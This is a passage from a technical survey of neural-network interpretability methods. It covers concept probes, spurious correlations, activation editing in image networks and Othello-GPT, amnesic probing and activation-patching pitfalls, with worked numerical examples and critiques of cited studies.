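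Their main network was ResNet50, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. They read the activations from a block of layers near the output, roughly 100,000 for each photograph. The concepts came from Broden, a collection of images in which people have outlined the objects. They kept objects that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the image area, such as cars, dogs and buildings. They trained each probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it, and tested it on 100 of each.

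### Training a probe on another probe's mistakes

The researchers first trained a standard linear probe for each concept, such as "car". They then ran it on more photographs without cars until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them as containing one. They used these 50 photographs as the positive examples for a new linear probe, the false-positive probe, which was never trained on a photograph of a car. On ordinary test photographs, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the false-positive probes 74%.

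The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). For comparison, the standard probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the standard probes rely heavily on spurious correlations, using features that help to predict a concept but are not necessary for it. For instance, the images that the "car" probe got wrong tended to show roads and buildings.

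The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. Each standard probe classified all its training photographs correctly, so it labels the 50 negatives "absent". It also labels the 50 mistakes "present", because that is how the researchers chose them. The standard probe therefore already classifies the false-positive probe's training set perfectly, and the two would probably be similar whatever the standard probe detects. Some mistakes may also share real features of the concept. Those for "dog" seem to have features of living animals, and a probe that mistakes a cat for a dog is not relying on the background. The experiment shows that a probe can reach 74% without any examples of its concept, but it doesn't show how much of the 81% comes from roads and grass.

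### Three measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define "concept alignment" as how well a probe captures the intended concept, and propose three ways to measure it. A probe for "horse" that reacts mostly to grass can illustrate all three.

Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy on test photographs after the researchers replace the backgrounds with random images that don't contain the concept. A probe that relies on grass to detect horses will probably miss a horse on a beach.

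The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for the concept comes from inside the object's outline. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which looks for one pattern at every position in the picture. A linear probe's total, w·h + b, therefore splits into one contribution per position:

φ(position) = b/P + Σ w·h, summed over the channels at that position,

where P is the number of positions. The score is the sum of the positive contributions inside the outline divided by the sum of all positive contributions, averaged over the photographs. Suppose that a picture has only four positions. The horse contributes 0.4, two patches of grass contribute 1.2 and 0.4, and the sky contributes −0.5. The total is 1.5, so the probe gives "horse" a probability of 0.82, but the segmentation score is 0.4/2.0 = 0.2. If a new background contributes −0.3 at each of its three positions,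 the total falls to −0.5 and the probe misses the horse, which lowers its hard accuracy.

Augmentation robustness measures how far a probe's reading moves when the picture changes but the concept stays. The researchers mirrored the photographs, removed the colour, added noise or replaced the background. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and Δh is the change in the activations, the robustness is

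R = 1 − |v·Δh| / |Δh|, averaged over the photographs.

Suppose one activation responds to horses and another to grass, and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the grass changes the activations by (0, −2), so R = 1 − 1.6/2 = 0.2. A probe with the direction (1, 0), which gives grass no weight, would have R = 1.

Two of these measures, robustness and the segmentation score, need a baseline. With 100,000 activations, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given change, so its robustness would average above 0.99 even though it detects nothing. High robustness therefore means little unless the probe is also accurate. A probe whose positive contributions were spread evenly over the picture would get a segmentation score equal to the share of the picture the object covers. If the objects covered 15% of an average picture, a score of 0.16 would be hardly better than an even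 spread.

### Which probes did better

The researchers compared several probe designs. The classifier is the standard linear probe, and the difference of means is the one Marks and Tegmark preferred for truth. The segmentation probe learns to predict from each position's contribution whether that position lies inside the object's outline. The mixed probe averages the directions of the classifier and the segmentation probe.

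Each design had two versions. One has a separate weight for each channel at each position, so it can treat a horse on the left differently from a horse on the right. The other is translation-invariant and has a single weight per channel, shared across all positions. The table gives averages over five repetitions, with separate weights before the slash and shared weights after it.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
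|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 / 0.848 | 0.551 / 0.571 | 0.161 / 0.186 | 0.938 / 0.957 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 / 0.823 | 0.535 / 0.539 | 0.143 / 0.155 | 0.908 / 0.913 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 / 0.728 | 0.590 / 0.607 | 0.231 / 0.225 | 0.990 / 0.993 |
| Mixed | 0.831 / 0.848 | 0.571 / 0.586 | 0.193 / 0.205 | 0.957 / 0.968 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the standard classifier lost most of its advantage over guessing when the backgrounds were new. Sharing the weights raised both kinds of accuracy for every design, though only slightly for the difference of means. We would expect this if many of the separate weights had fitted coincidences in 100 training photographs. For example, several probes for "building" reacted to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Probes with shared weights reacted to the corners much less.

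Segmentation probes had the best hard accuracy, but they need outlined objects for training and did worst on ordinary photographs. They also tended to favour textures. For example, the one for "car" seems to respond to shiny metal, which is at least part of a car but is also found in kitchens. The mixed probe with shared weights looks like the best compromise, but no design exceeded 0.61 on the new backgrounds.

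More training data helped the classifiers but not the difference of means. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach hardly moves the average, whereas a classifier can shift its boundary to fit it. The main results come from one network and 100 labelled photographs per probe, compared with 800 pictures in the train experiments. A probe with more labels might therefore do better than those in the table.

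Hard accuracy may also underrate the probes. A horse cut out and placed on an unrelated background makes an odd picture, and each activation near the output depends on a large part of that picture. ResNet50 may therefore encode the horse less clearly than in the original photograph, which would partly explain why the probe misses it.

### Is the fault in the probe or in the network?

A horse probe can fail on beach photographs for two reasons. The main network may encode horses clearly in any setting, but the probe learned to use grass because horses and grass appeared together in its training photographs. Better probe data would fix that. Or the main network may encode only the grass, in which case the defect is in the main network and no probe could find the horse.

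To test whether the activations encode horses, one can train a new probe on equal numbers of photographs of horses on grass, horses elsewhere, grass without horses, and neither, so that grass doesn't predict whether a horse is present. If the new probe does well in each of the four groups, the activations encode horses and the fault lay with the old probe. The average over the groups isn't enough, because a probe that reacts only to grass gets two groups completely right and two completely wrong.

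Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran tests of this kind in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One main network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. The researchers varied how often the background matched the bird in training. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, first with the usual backgrounds and then with the bird on plain grey.

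| Training pictures with a matching background | Usual backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row had never trained on a mismatched picture, and it misclassified most of the pictures in its worst group. But when the background was removed, it recognised the birds nearly as well as the other networks did, so it must have encoded the birds even though it relied on the background. It may have learned to do this in earlier training, because it started from ImageNet weights and ImageNet includes many kinds of birds.

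They therefore also trained networks from scratch on two-part pictures. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the easy digit and scored 0% in the worst group. A linear classifier trained on balanced groups could still use the last convolutional layer to tell 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy. It could do the same for cars and trucks only if the halves disagreed in at least 1% of the training pictures. The car-and-truck network trained on halves that never disagreed is the best candidate here for one that encodes mainly the correlate (the digit), although a linear classifier could have missed a nonlinear encoding of the vehicle.

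*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) supports the more optimistic reading. Training methods designed to protect the worst group improved results mostly by reweighting features in the last layer, and ordinary training produced features of similar quality. But *Freeze then Train* (2022) found that ordinary training can make the concept harder to recover when the concept predicts the training labels less reliably than its correlate does. A main network's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that it encodes the concept.

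To find out whether ResNet50's output depends on the direction a probe has found, researchers would still have to edit the activations.

### Drawn pictures and photographs

Balanced groups are easy to produce when a program draws the pictures. In the train experiments, the program varied most features at random, and covering individual wagons gave some evidence that the mapping networks responded to the right ones. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, used drawn pictures to study what happens when two concepts become linked. Their pictures contain small shapes with different colours and textures, and they trained main networks on three versions:

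- All combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally likely.
- Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have other colours.
- Every triangle is red, and everything red is a triangle.

The probes for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated in the first version and slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two probes for the same concept. To separate the two concepts, any probe would need a picture unlike those in the third version, such as a red square.

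Even the weak link in the second version led to a misleading result. One class depended only on whether a picture contained a striped triangle, but nudging the activations in the "red" direction also made the network more likely to predict that class. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the main network used colour, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. But it could use red as additional evidence and still get all of these right. Pictures of red striped squares would test whether it does.

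Concepts are already correlated in photographs. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' study, the probes for "countertop" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.54, and those for "sky" and "toilet" had a similarity of −0.37, so the toilet probe probably detects, in part, that the picture was taken indoors. Photographs of bathrooms without toilets and of toilets outdoors would separate the two concepts, but they are rare.

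Labels for medical features are also less certain. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and probed it for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. These probes were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random photographs of skin, and 60% to 75% accurate when experts had labelled the negative examples as lacking the feature. But the more accurate probes may be detecting a different feature, since a probe trained to tell irregular streaks from no streaks can succeed by detecting streaks of any kind. Probes for irrelevant features, such as a ruler or dark corners, were 80% to 90% accurate. A ruler is easy to recognise and clearly present or absent, whereas regular streaks shade into irregular ones. This fits the finding in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* that concepts are often harder to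 learn than the classes they are supposed to explain.

### Concepts from two million classes

In all of these studies, people chose the concepts before looking at the activations. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* calls it an "as-yet unfounded conjecture" that categories chosen this way suit the network. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, extend that work and start from the neurons instead. Their main network sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, kitchens and streets, with about 86% accuracy on validation images. For each of the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer, they proceeded as follows:

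1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network. Those that activate the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum are positive examples, and those that activate it to at most 20% are negative examples.
2. Link the objects labelled in each photograph to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
3. Use the search program ECII to find the class, or combination of classes, that best separates the positive from the negative examples.
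4. Search Google Images for the resulting label and run up to 200 new pictures through the network.

The program considers two million candidate labels, so nobody has to guess in advance that a neuron might respond to crosswalks. But some of those labels will fit by coincidence, and the program's score, called coverage, is a poor way to detect them. Coverage is the share of examples that a label classifies correctly. If only 5 of 1,000 examples are positive, a label that matches no examples at all still scores 0.995. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new pictures found with it activated the neuron it was meant to describe.

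The labels therefore need to be checked on new pictures. Dalal and colleagues used 80% of the new pictures for a first check and counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the label's pictures in that check activated the neuron. Of the 50 neurons that were ever active, 20 passed. On the remaining pictures, 19 of the 20 were significantly more active for their own label than for other labels. The exception was the neuron labelled "building", which was activated by 81% of the building pictures and 73% of the others.

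The first check ignores how often a neuron responds to pictures of other things. The neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, was active for 96% of central reservation pictures but also for 85% of other pictures. Some of those other responses may not be errors, because a picture found by searching for "road, car" can easily show a central reservation too. Combining neurons reduced the responses to other pictures. One neuron for "skyscraper" was active for 99% of skyscraper pictures and 70% of others, while four such neurons were active together for 81% and 13%.

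Even with a large vocabulary, the search can name a correlate of what a neuron detects. The neuron labelled "footboard, chain", mentioned earlier, passed both checks. GPT-4, a language model given lists of the objects in the same kinds of examples, called this neuron "bedroom". That label fitted better. The neuron was activated by 96% of the pictures for "bedroom" and 36% of others, compared with 89% and 67% for "footboard, chain", although the comparison pictures differed. The search had linked photographs to the hierarchy only through the objects in them, so it could not use the scene label "bedroom" and instead named a piece of furniture found in bedrooms.

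Dalal and colleagues also estimated error margins for each label by measuring how often pictures without the concept activated the neuron above a given level. To test these margins on other photographs, they paid people to add missing labels to 1,050 images from ADE20K, the collection that had supplied the training photographs. Many margins held, but some did not. For "crosswalk", the error rate at 40% of the neuron's maximum activation was 1.5% on the Google pictures and 9.8% on ADE20K.

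The share of a neuron's detections that are wrong depends partly on how rare the concept is. Dalal and colleagues estimate that 12.4% of pictures without a buffet activate the "buffet" neuron to more than 20% of its maximum, and they infer that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That doesn't follow, because if one photograph in 100 shows a buffet, more than nine in ten detections would be wrong, even if the neuron responded to every buffet.

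## Changing activations to test whether a network uses a concept

Even a carefully controlled probe can't show that the main network's output depends on a concept, as the example of the small network with an unused second bit showed. To test whether it does, researchers change some of the main network's activations while it is running.

Suppose the earlier layers turn the picture x into activations h, and the later layers turn h into the output g(h). Researchers replace h with edited activations h′, for which a mapping network gives a different value of the concept, and compute g(h′). If the edit switches "has a reinforced car" from absent to present, the output should change to the correct one for the same train with a reinforced car.

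The comparison requires a rule for the right output, such as the ontology for the train pictures. It also requires inputs whose outputs should stay the same, because an edit that merely disrupts the network will also change some outputs.

### Adding and removing concepts in a train network

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested this on network A, which recognises type A trains. They first described the method in a preprint, *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (2023). The idea comes partly from optogenetics, a technique that neuroscientists use to switch particular neurons on or off to learn what they do. For each concept, the procedure is:

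1. Run 200 pictures with the concept and 200 without it through the main network.
2. For each unit, estimate how its activation a is distributed in the two groups, and compute r = 1 − ∫ min(f₁(a), f₀(a)) da. Here f₁ is the distribution with the concept and f₀ the distribution without it. The integral measures how much they overlap, so r is 1 for a unit that separates the groups perfectly and 0 for one that behaves the same in both.
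3. Select the units whose r exceeds a threshold.
4. Calculate each selected unit's median activation in each group.
5. To add the concept to a new picture, set the selected units to their medians for "present". To remove it, set them to their medians for "absent". Then let the main network finish its calculation.

Network A has about two million units, and the procedure selected between 10 and 40 of them for each concept, mostly in the dense layers. For the four concepts relevant to type A, the 20 best units had an average r between 0.87 and 0.96. For three of the four irrelevant concepts, the average was between 0.22 and 0.32. The fourth, "mixed train", averaged 0.67, probably because every mixed train has a passenger car, a concept that is relevant to type A.

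The table shows how often the output was what the ontology required, in per cent.

| Concept | Units changed | Added, output should stay | Added, output should change | Removed, output should stay | Removed, output should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Has a passenger car | 21 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 | 91.0 |
| Has a reinforced car | 18 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 92.0 |
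| War train | 11 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

These results are much better evidence that the network uses the concept than the readouts. A train with a passenger car and no reinforced car is normally not type A, but changing 18 units out of two million made the network classify it as type A in nearly every case. The method also needs few labels. More than 90% of outputs were as expected with as few as 60 labelled pictures, including those used to set the threshold.

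The evidence is somewhat weaker because De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose the threshold by editing validation pictures and checking whether the main network gave the expected output. This means they selected the units partly for their effect on the output. Testing on new pictures guards against a chance fit to the validation pictures, but not against selecting units that represent "type A" itself. Every war train is type A, so switching on such units would look like a successful injection of "war train".

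"Has a reinforced car" is a better test, because adding a reinforced car to a freight train with no passenger car should leave the output at "not type A". An edit that only switched on "type A" would give the wrong output for these trains. The 99.0% in the table is evidence against this explanation if the test set contained many such trains, but the set could also contain trains that were already type A, and the study does not give the proportions. Injecting an irrelevant concept such as "has an open-roof car" would have been a useful control, since the output should never change.

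### A one-way connection between two concepts

The passenger-car edits failed more often than most, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used mapping networks to find out why. When they added "empty train" to 1,000 pictures of trains with passenger cars, the readout for "has a passenger car" switched to absent in 95.6% of them. But when they added "has a passenger car" to 1,000 empty trains, the readout for "empty train" switched to absent in only 2%. They conclude that network A has learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that having a passenger car rules out a train being empty.

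Those two statements are logically equivalent, but a network can treat them differently because its calculations run in one direction. The units for "empty train" may depend on signs of empty wagons that the passenger-car edit doesn't change. The network would then have evidence for both a passenger car and an empty train, and would still output "type A".

The 95.6% could be an effect of how the mapping network was trained. A mapping network trained on ordinary pictures can learn to treat an active "empty train" unit as evidence against a passenger car, since the two never occur together. Switching on that unit would then change the readout directly, whatever the main network had learned about the relation. The 2% is harder to explain this way, and it also agrees with the errors in the output.

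### Repairing wrong answers

The same edits can test a diagnosis of why a network made an error. If network A misses a type A train and the mapping network's output indicates that A failed to detect the reinforced car, adding the concept should correct the answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried this on the trains that network A had wrongly classified as "not type A". When the mapping network had missed a reinforced car in the picture, adding the concept corrected 96.1% of the outputs. For missed passenger cars, it corrected 98.7%.

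This is some of the most direct evidence that concept mapping can help explain individual mistakes. It suggests that the mistakes arose in the layers that detect the parts of the train, and that the later layers would have responded correctly if they had received the missing information. But network A is wrong on only about 1% of pictures, so the result applies to rare errors in an accurate network. Adding the concept would not help a network that had never learned to connect reinforced cars with type A.

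### Traffic signs and a breed of dog

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a network to distinguish four types of traffic sign: road closed, other prohibitory signs, the end of all restrictions, and the end of a specific restriction. They edited the network's activations for two concepts, "has a black symbol" and "has a black band". Adding the black symbol concept to a road-closed sign should change the output to "other prohibitory sign", and adding the black band concept should change it to "end of all restrictions". The outputs were as expected in 91.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the concept and the kind of test. Editing the black symbol concept required changing 148 units and the black band concept 43, perhaps because symbols vary more in shape.

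The result is quite persuasive if the four types correspond to the four combinations of symbol and band, as these examples suggest. The same edit for "black band" would then have to produce "end of all restrictions" for a sign without a symbol and "end of a specific restriction" for a sign with one, which an edit that always pushed towards one class could not do.

The experiment on ordinary photographs is less convincing. It used MobileNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, and the concept "face of a Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog breed that is also one of the network's output classes. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite covered the dogs' faces in the validation photographs and then added the concept by changing 109 units.

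| Ridgeback photographs | Correct first choice | Correct class among first five |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 100% |
| Face covered | 36% | 64% |
| Face covered, concept added | 64% | 88% |

The edit recovered most of the loss. It also corrected 48% of 329 photographs that the network had misclassified. But a ridgeback's face is almost as specific as the class itself, so the 109 units may encode "ridgeback" in general. The test also included only ridgebacks, so an edit that made the network classify any dog as a ridgeback would have scored just as well. Adding the concept to photographs of other breeds, or adding another breed's face to ridgebacks, could show whether the edit is specific. It would be harder to decide which output to expect, though, because these photographs have no ontology that gives the right answer for a dog of one breed with the face of another.

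### The board inside Othello-GPT

A board game has exact rules, so researchers can work out the right output for almost any edit. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The network receives each move as the name of a square, such as A4, and is not given the board, colours or rules. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a version on games that began with only three of the four possible opening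 moves. On games that began with the fourth, this version's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. The table gives error rates in per cent, with the best layer for each probe.

| Main network | First choice is illegal | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 93.29 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 5.17 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
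| Random legal games | 0.01 | 20.4 | 1.7 |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong on about 47% of squares, so the board is partly readable even from the random network, as expected if that network passes on some information about the moves. The nonlinear probe is much more accurate than the linear one on the trained networks but hardly more accurate on the random network, which means that a probe of this size can't work out the board from a record of the moves alone.

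The championship network falls between the others in both skill and how easily concepts can be read from it. This fits the idea that better networks make relevant concepts easier to read. But the championship network also learned from far fewer games, and from a different kind of game, so we can't tell whether skill explains the difference.

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the nonlinear probe reported a different colour for one chosen square. They repeated the step

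h′ = h − α · ∂L/∂h,

where L is the probe's error measured against the desired board and α is the size of the step. The probe's weights stay fixed, and the activations change to fit the desired readout.

They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 ordinary positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. Over 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

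The network could not have learned responses to the impossible boards from its training games, but it still applied something like the rules of Othello to them. This is strong evidence that the representation affects the predicted moves, much stronger than a probe accuracy of 98%.

A researcher who edits only one layer could easily see no change in the output and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the board state. Li and colleagues had to edit every layer from the fourth onwards. In an example they describe, the next layer restored the square's original colour after the first edit, and the change persisted only after further edits. Later layers can still draw on activations from earlier moves, which the edit leaves unchanged.

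### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probes' failure that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure to the labels. Instead of "black" or "white", they labelled each disc "mine" if it was the colour of the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it was the opponent's colour. On the network trained on random games, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with 75.0% with the old ones.

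Given whose turn it is, each set of labels can be worked out from the other. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. To read "black" from an activation for "mine" and an activation for the turn, a probe has to check whether the two match, which requires a nonlinear probe, as in the earlier example with two bits. This would also explain the 75%, since about half of the squares are empty, and a probe that recognises those and guesses the colour of the rest would be right about three quarters of the time.

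The choice of labels had therefore made a simple representation look complicated. "Mine" and "yours" suit the task because, with these labels, the rules for a legal move are the same for both players. A person watching a game would naturally think in black and white, and so would a researcher labelling the probe data.

Nanda and colleagues report a random-weight baseline accuracy of 34% to 37%. This is puzzling, because always answering "empty" would be right about half the time, and a trained probe should at least match that. The random-weight results from Li and colleagues are safer to rely on, even though they used the old labels.

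Linear probes also make the edits simpler. To turn a square from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted moves.

| Edit | Activations unchanged | Gradient edit with nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
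| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simpler edit works at least as well, which supports the linear description. Nanda and colleagues also had to change several layers to get a reliable effect. They suggest that the network may use information from earlier layers or partly repair its calculation after an edit.

They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, even when they required only the squares that make each move legal. This suggests that the network does not always work out the board first and then the legal moves. Late in the game most squares are full and most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board still changed the predictions as expected then, with 0.112 errors instead of 1.988. The network therefore seems to use both the board and some other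 method to predict legal moves.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for relative colours succeeds even on an Othello-GPT with one layer. A probe alone would not show whether this network uses the board in the same way as the deeper one.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) states the broader claim people have drawn from these experiments, that language models trained on Othello moves can form a relevant model of the game, including the board layout. The edits support this for one small network whose task depends almost entirely on the board. A network trained on ordinary text has many more ways to predict the next word, and for most concepts, no rule determines the correct prediction after an edit.

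### Removing a concept

When there is no such rule, researchers can remove a concept from the network's activations and measure how much worse the network performs. Elazar and colleagues call this "amnesic probing" and apply it to BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). If a language model uses parts of speech to predict words, removing that information should make its predictions worse.

For a yes-or-no concept and a linear probe with weights w, the edit is

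h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w.

The second term is the part of h that lies along w, so subtracting it makes the weighted sum zero, and the original probe then gives the same answer for every input. For example, with h = (5, 4) and w = (1, −1), the weighted sum is 1 and |w|² is 2, so h̃ = (5, 4) − ½(1, −1) = (4.5, 4.5). A new probe may still find the concept along another direction, so researchers fit one, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear probes do no better than guessing.

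The main finding of *Amnesic Probing* is that high probe accuracy does not mean that BERT uses the probed information to predict words. Choosing concepts to study by their probe scores is therefore risky.

A fall in performance can be misleading too, because removing 50 directions out of several hundred may damage a network whatever those directions encode. Researchers therefore need to compare the damage with that caused by removing the same number of random directions.

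If removing a concept does not reduce performance, the network may still use that concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the network may rely on another copy of the information or another route to the output. Suppose that activations h1 and h2 carry the same concept and the output is the larger of the two. Removing the concept from only one of them leaves the output unchanged, but removing it from both changes the output. Nonlinear information that linear probes can't detect may also survive the removal, and later layers could use it.

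If adding the concept "has a reinforced car" makes the output "type A", the edited units are enough to produce that output in that setting. If removing the concept prevents that output, the network needed those units to produce it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran both tests, which makes their train results more informative than results from either test alone.

### Reading a concept and writing it

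Both kinds of edit often change the activations along the direction given by the probe's weights. This can be a mistake even if the probe is perfect, because its weights may serve partly to cancel out unrelated features, as in the earlier example with truth and sentence length. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) distinguishes a concept's decoding direction, which extracts its value from the activations, from its encoding direction, along which the network writes that value.

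Suppose that a layer has two activations and encodes two quantities in them: a concept c, which is 0 or 1, and something unrelated, s, such as brightness. Let

h = c·(2, 1) + s·(1, 1).

The network writes the concept along (2, 1). A probe can read it along (1, −1), because h1 − h2 = (2c + s) − (c + s) = c, whatever the brightness.

A picture without the concept and with brightness 3 has h = (3, 3). Adding either the writing direction, which gives (5, 4), or half of the reading direction, which gives (3.5, 2.5), makes the probe report 1. The table shows what each change does in two possible main networks. The first outputs 2h2 − h1, which always equals s, so it ignores the concept. The second outputs h1 + h2, which equals 3c + 2s, so it uses the concept.

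| Activations | Probe's reading | Output that ignores the concept | Output that uses the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 3) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Edited along the writing direction: (5, 4) | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Edited along the reading direction: (3.5, 2.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |

The test gives the right answer for both networks when the edit uses the writing direction, and the wrong answer for both when it uses the reading direction. Editing along the reading direction also halves the brightness from 3 to 1.5. This changes the output that doesn't depend on the concept. The other output stays the same because the loss of brightness exactly cancels the concept's effect.

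Amnesic probing can go wrong in the same way. With the concept present and brightness 3, h is (5, 4), which the earlier calculation changed to (4.5, 4.5), the value for a picture without the concept and with brightness 4.5. This removes the concept but also raises the output that does not depend on the concept from 3 to 4.5, so a researcher would measure damage and wrongly attribute it to the loss of the concept.

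The difference-of-means probe points along the writing direction, as long as average brightness is the same in pictures with and without the concept. This helps explain why Marks and Tegmark's edits with it usually had larger effects than edits with other probes. The medians in the train study resemble this probe because they come from activations that occur with the concept. When de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite instead calculated values to satisfy a trained probe, the outputs were as expected in 89% to 92% of cases, compared with 92% to 98% for the medians.

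If the unrelated quantity varies with the concept, the difference of means is also wrong. Suppose pictures with the concept are brighter by 1 on average. The difference is then (2, 1) + (1, 1) = (3, 2), and adding it raises both the concept and the brightness. The output that ignores the concept goes from 3 to 4. In the drawn pictures where every triangle was red, an edit for "red" would also add some "triangle". Balanced probe data reduce this problem for edits as they do for readouts.

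### Edits that create unusual activations

An intervention may also produce activations that no real input would cause. In the train experiment, the edit changes about 16 units and leaves the others at the values the original picture produced. Some units then indicate a passenger car while others still respond to an empty wagon. The later layers never received such a mixture in training, so their response may be weak evidence of how they normally use the concept.

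This problem is more serious in some cases than in others. The impossible Othello boards were far from anything in the training games, yet the network still predicted the right moves. The train network's output stayed the same in at least 98% of cases where it should have, which would be unlikely if the edits had disrupted its calculations. But both tests could detect disruption only because the researchers knew the right output for each edit. With a concept such as honesty in a chatbot, a strange answer after an edit might come from the change to the concept or from a disrupted calculation.

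Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a subtler failure, in which the output changes exactly as expected but for the wrong reason. They study activation patching, which copies part of the activations from one run of the network into another. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch is

h′ = h + (v·(h* − h)) v,

where h* comes from an input with the concept and h from an input without it.

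Suppose that h1 is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses h1. A second unit, h2, determines the output but is 0 for every normal input. Let v = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the h1 and h2 directions. With h = (−1, 0) and h* = (1, 0), the patch adds (1, 1), so h′ = (0, 1). The output switches from 0 to 1, as if the network used the concept. But the patch has used the difference in h1 to change h2, and the two units are unconnected in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call the route through h2 a dormant pathway.

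This example is easy to detect because changing h1 alone has no effect. In a layer with thousands of activations, a researcher could find such a mixture without noticing, especially when searching for the direction that changes the output most. The train study ranks single units by how well they separate real pictures, which gives some protection because a unit that never varies would get a low score.

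Makelov and colleagues argue that patching needs supporting evidence. One check is to split the direction into the part that varies with the concept on normal inputs and the part that doesn't, then edit each part alone. If only the second part changes the output, the effect is probably an artefact. Another check is to compare the edit with a natural change to the input, such as redrawing the train with a reinforced car, and see whether later activations change in the same way.

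Even a clean edit tests only the inputs, layer and strength that the researchers tried. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works for one task or set of inputs may not work for another. In the signals experiment, for example, researchers would need to edit each pair of signals separately in the 11 "top" networks, using pictures with different patterns.

### Tracing what a probe reads

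Interventions show how a concept in the activations affects the output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues described a way to trace a concept back from a probe's readout to the calculations that produced it. They studied linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

The nonlinear blocks in a transformer make it hard to tell which earlier activations contributed to a later one. Palit and colleagues therefore replaced these blocks with transcoders, separate networks trained to reproduce each block's output as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. They could then trace the contributions through the sums. Researchers have mostly used such tracing to explain why a model predicts a particular next token, but here it is used to explain the probe's score,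 θ·h, where θ is the probe's direction.

For each text, the researchers made two graphs, one of the features that contribute to the probe's score and one of the features that contribute to the next token. They then removed the features that appeared only in the first graph, only in the second, or in both. The table shows the probe's score after each removal and, in brackets, the share of texts for which the next token changed.

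| Model and concept | Score before removal | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |
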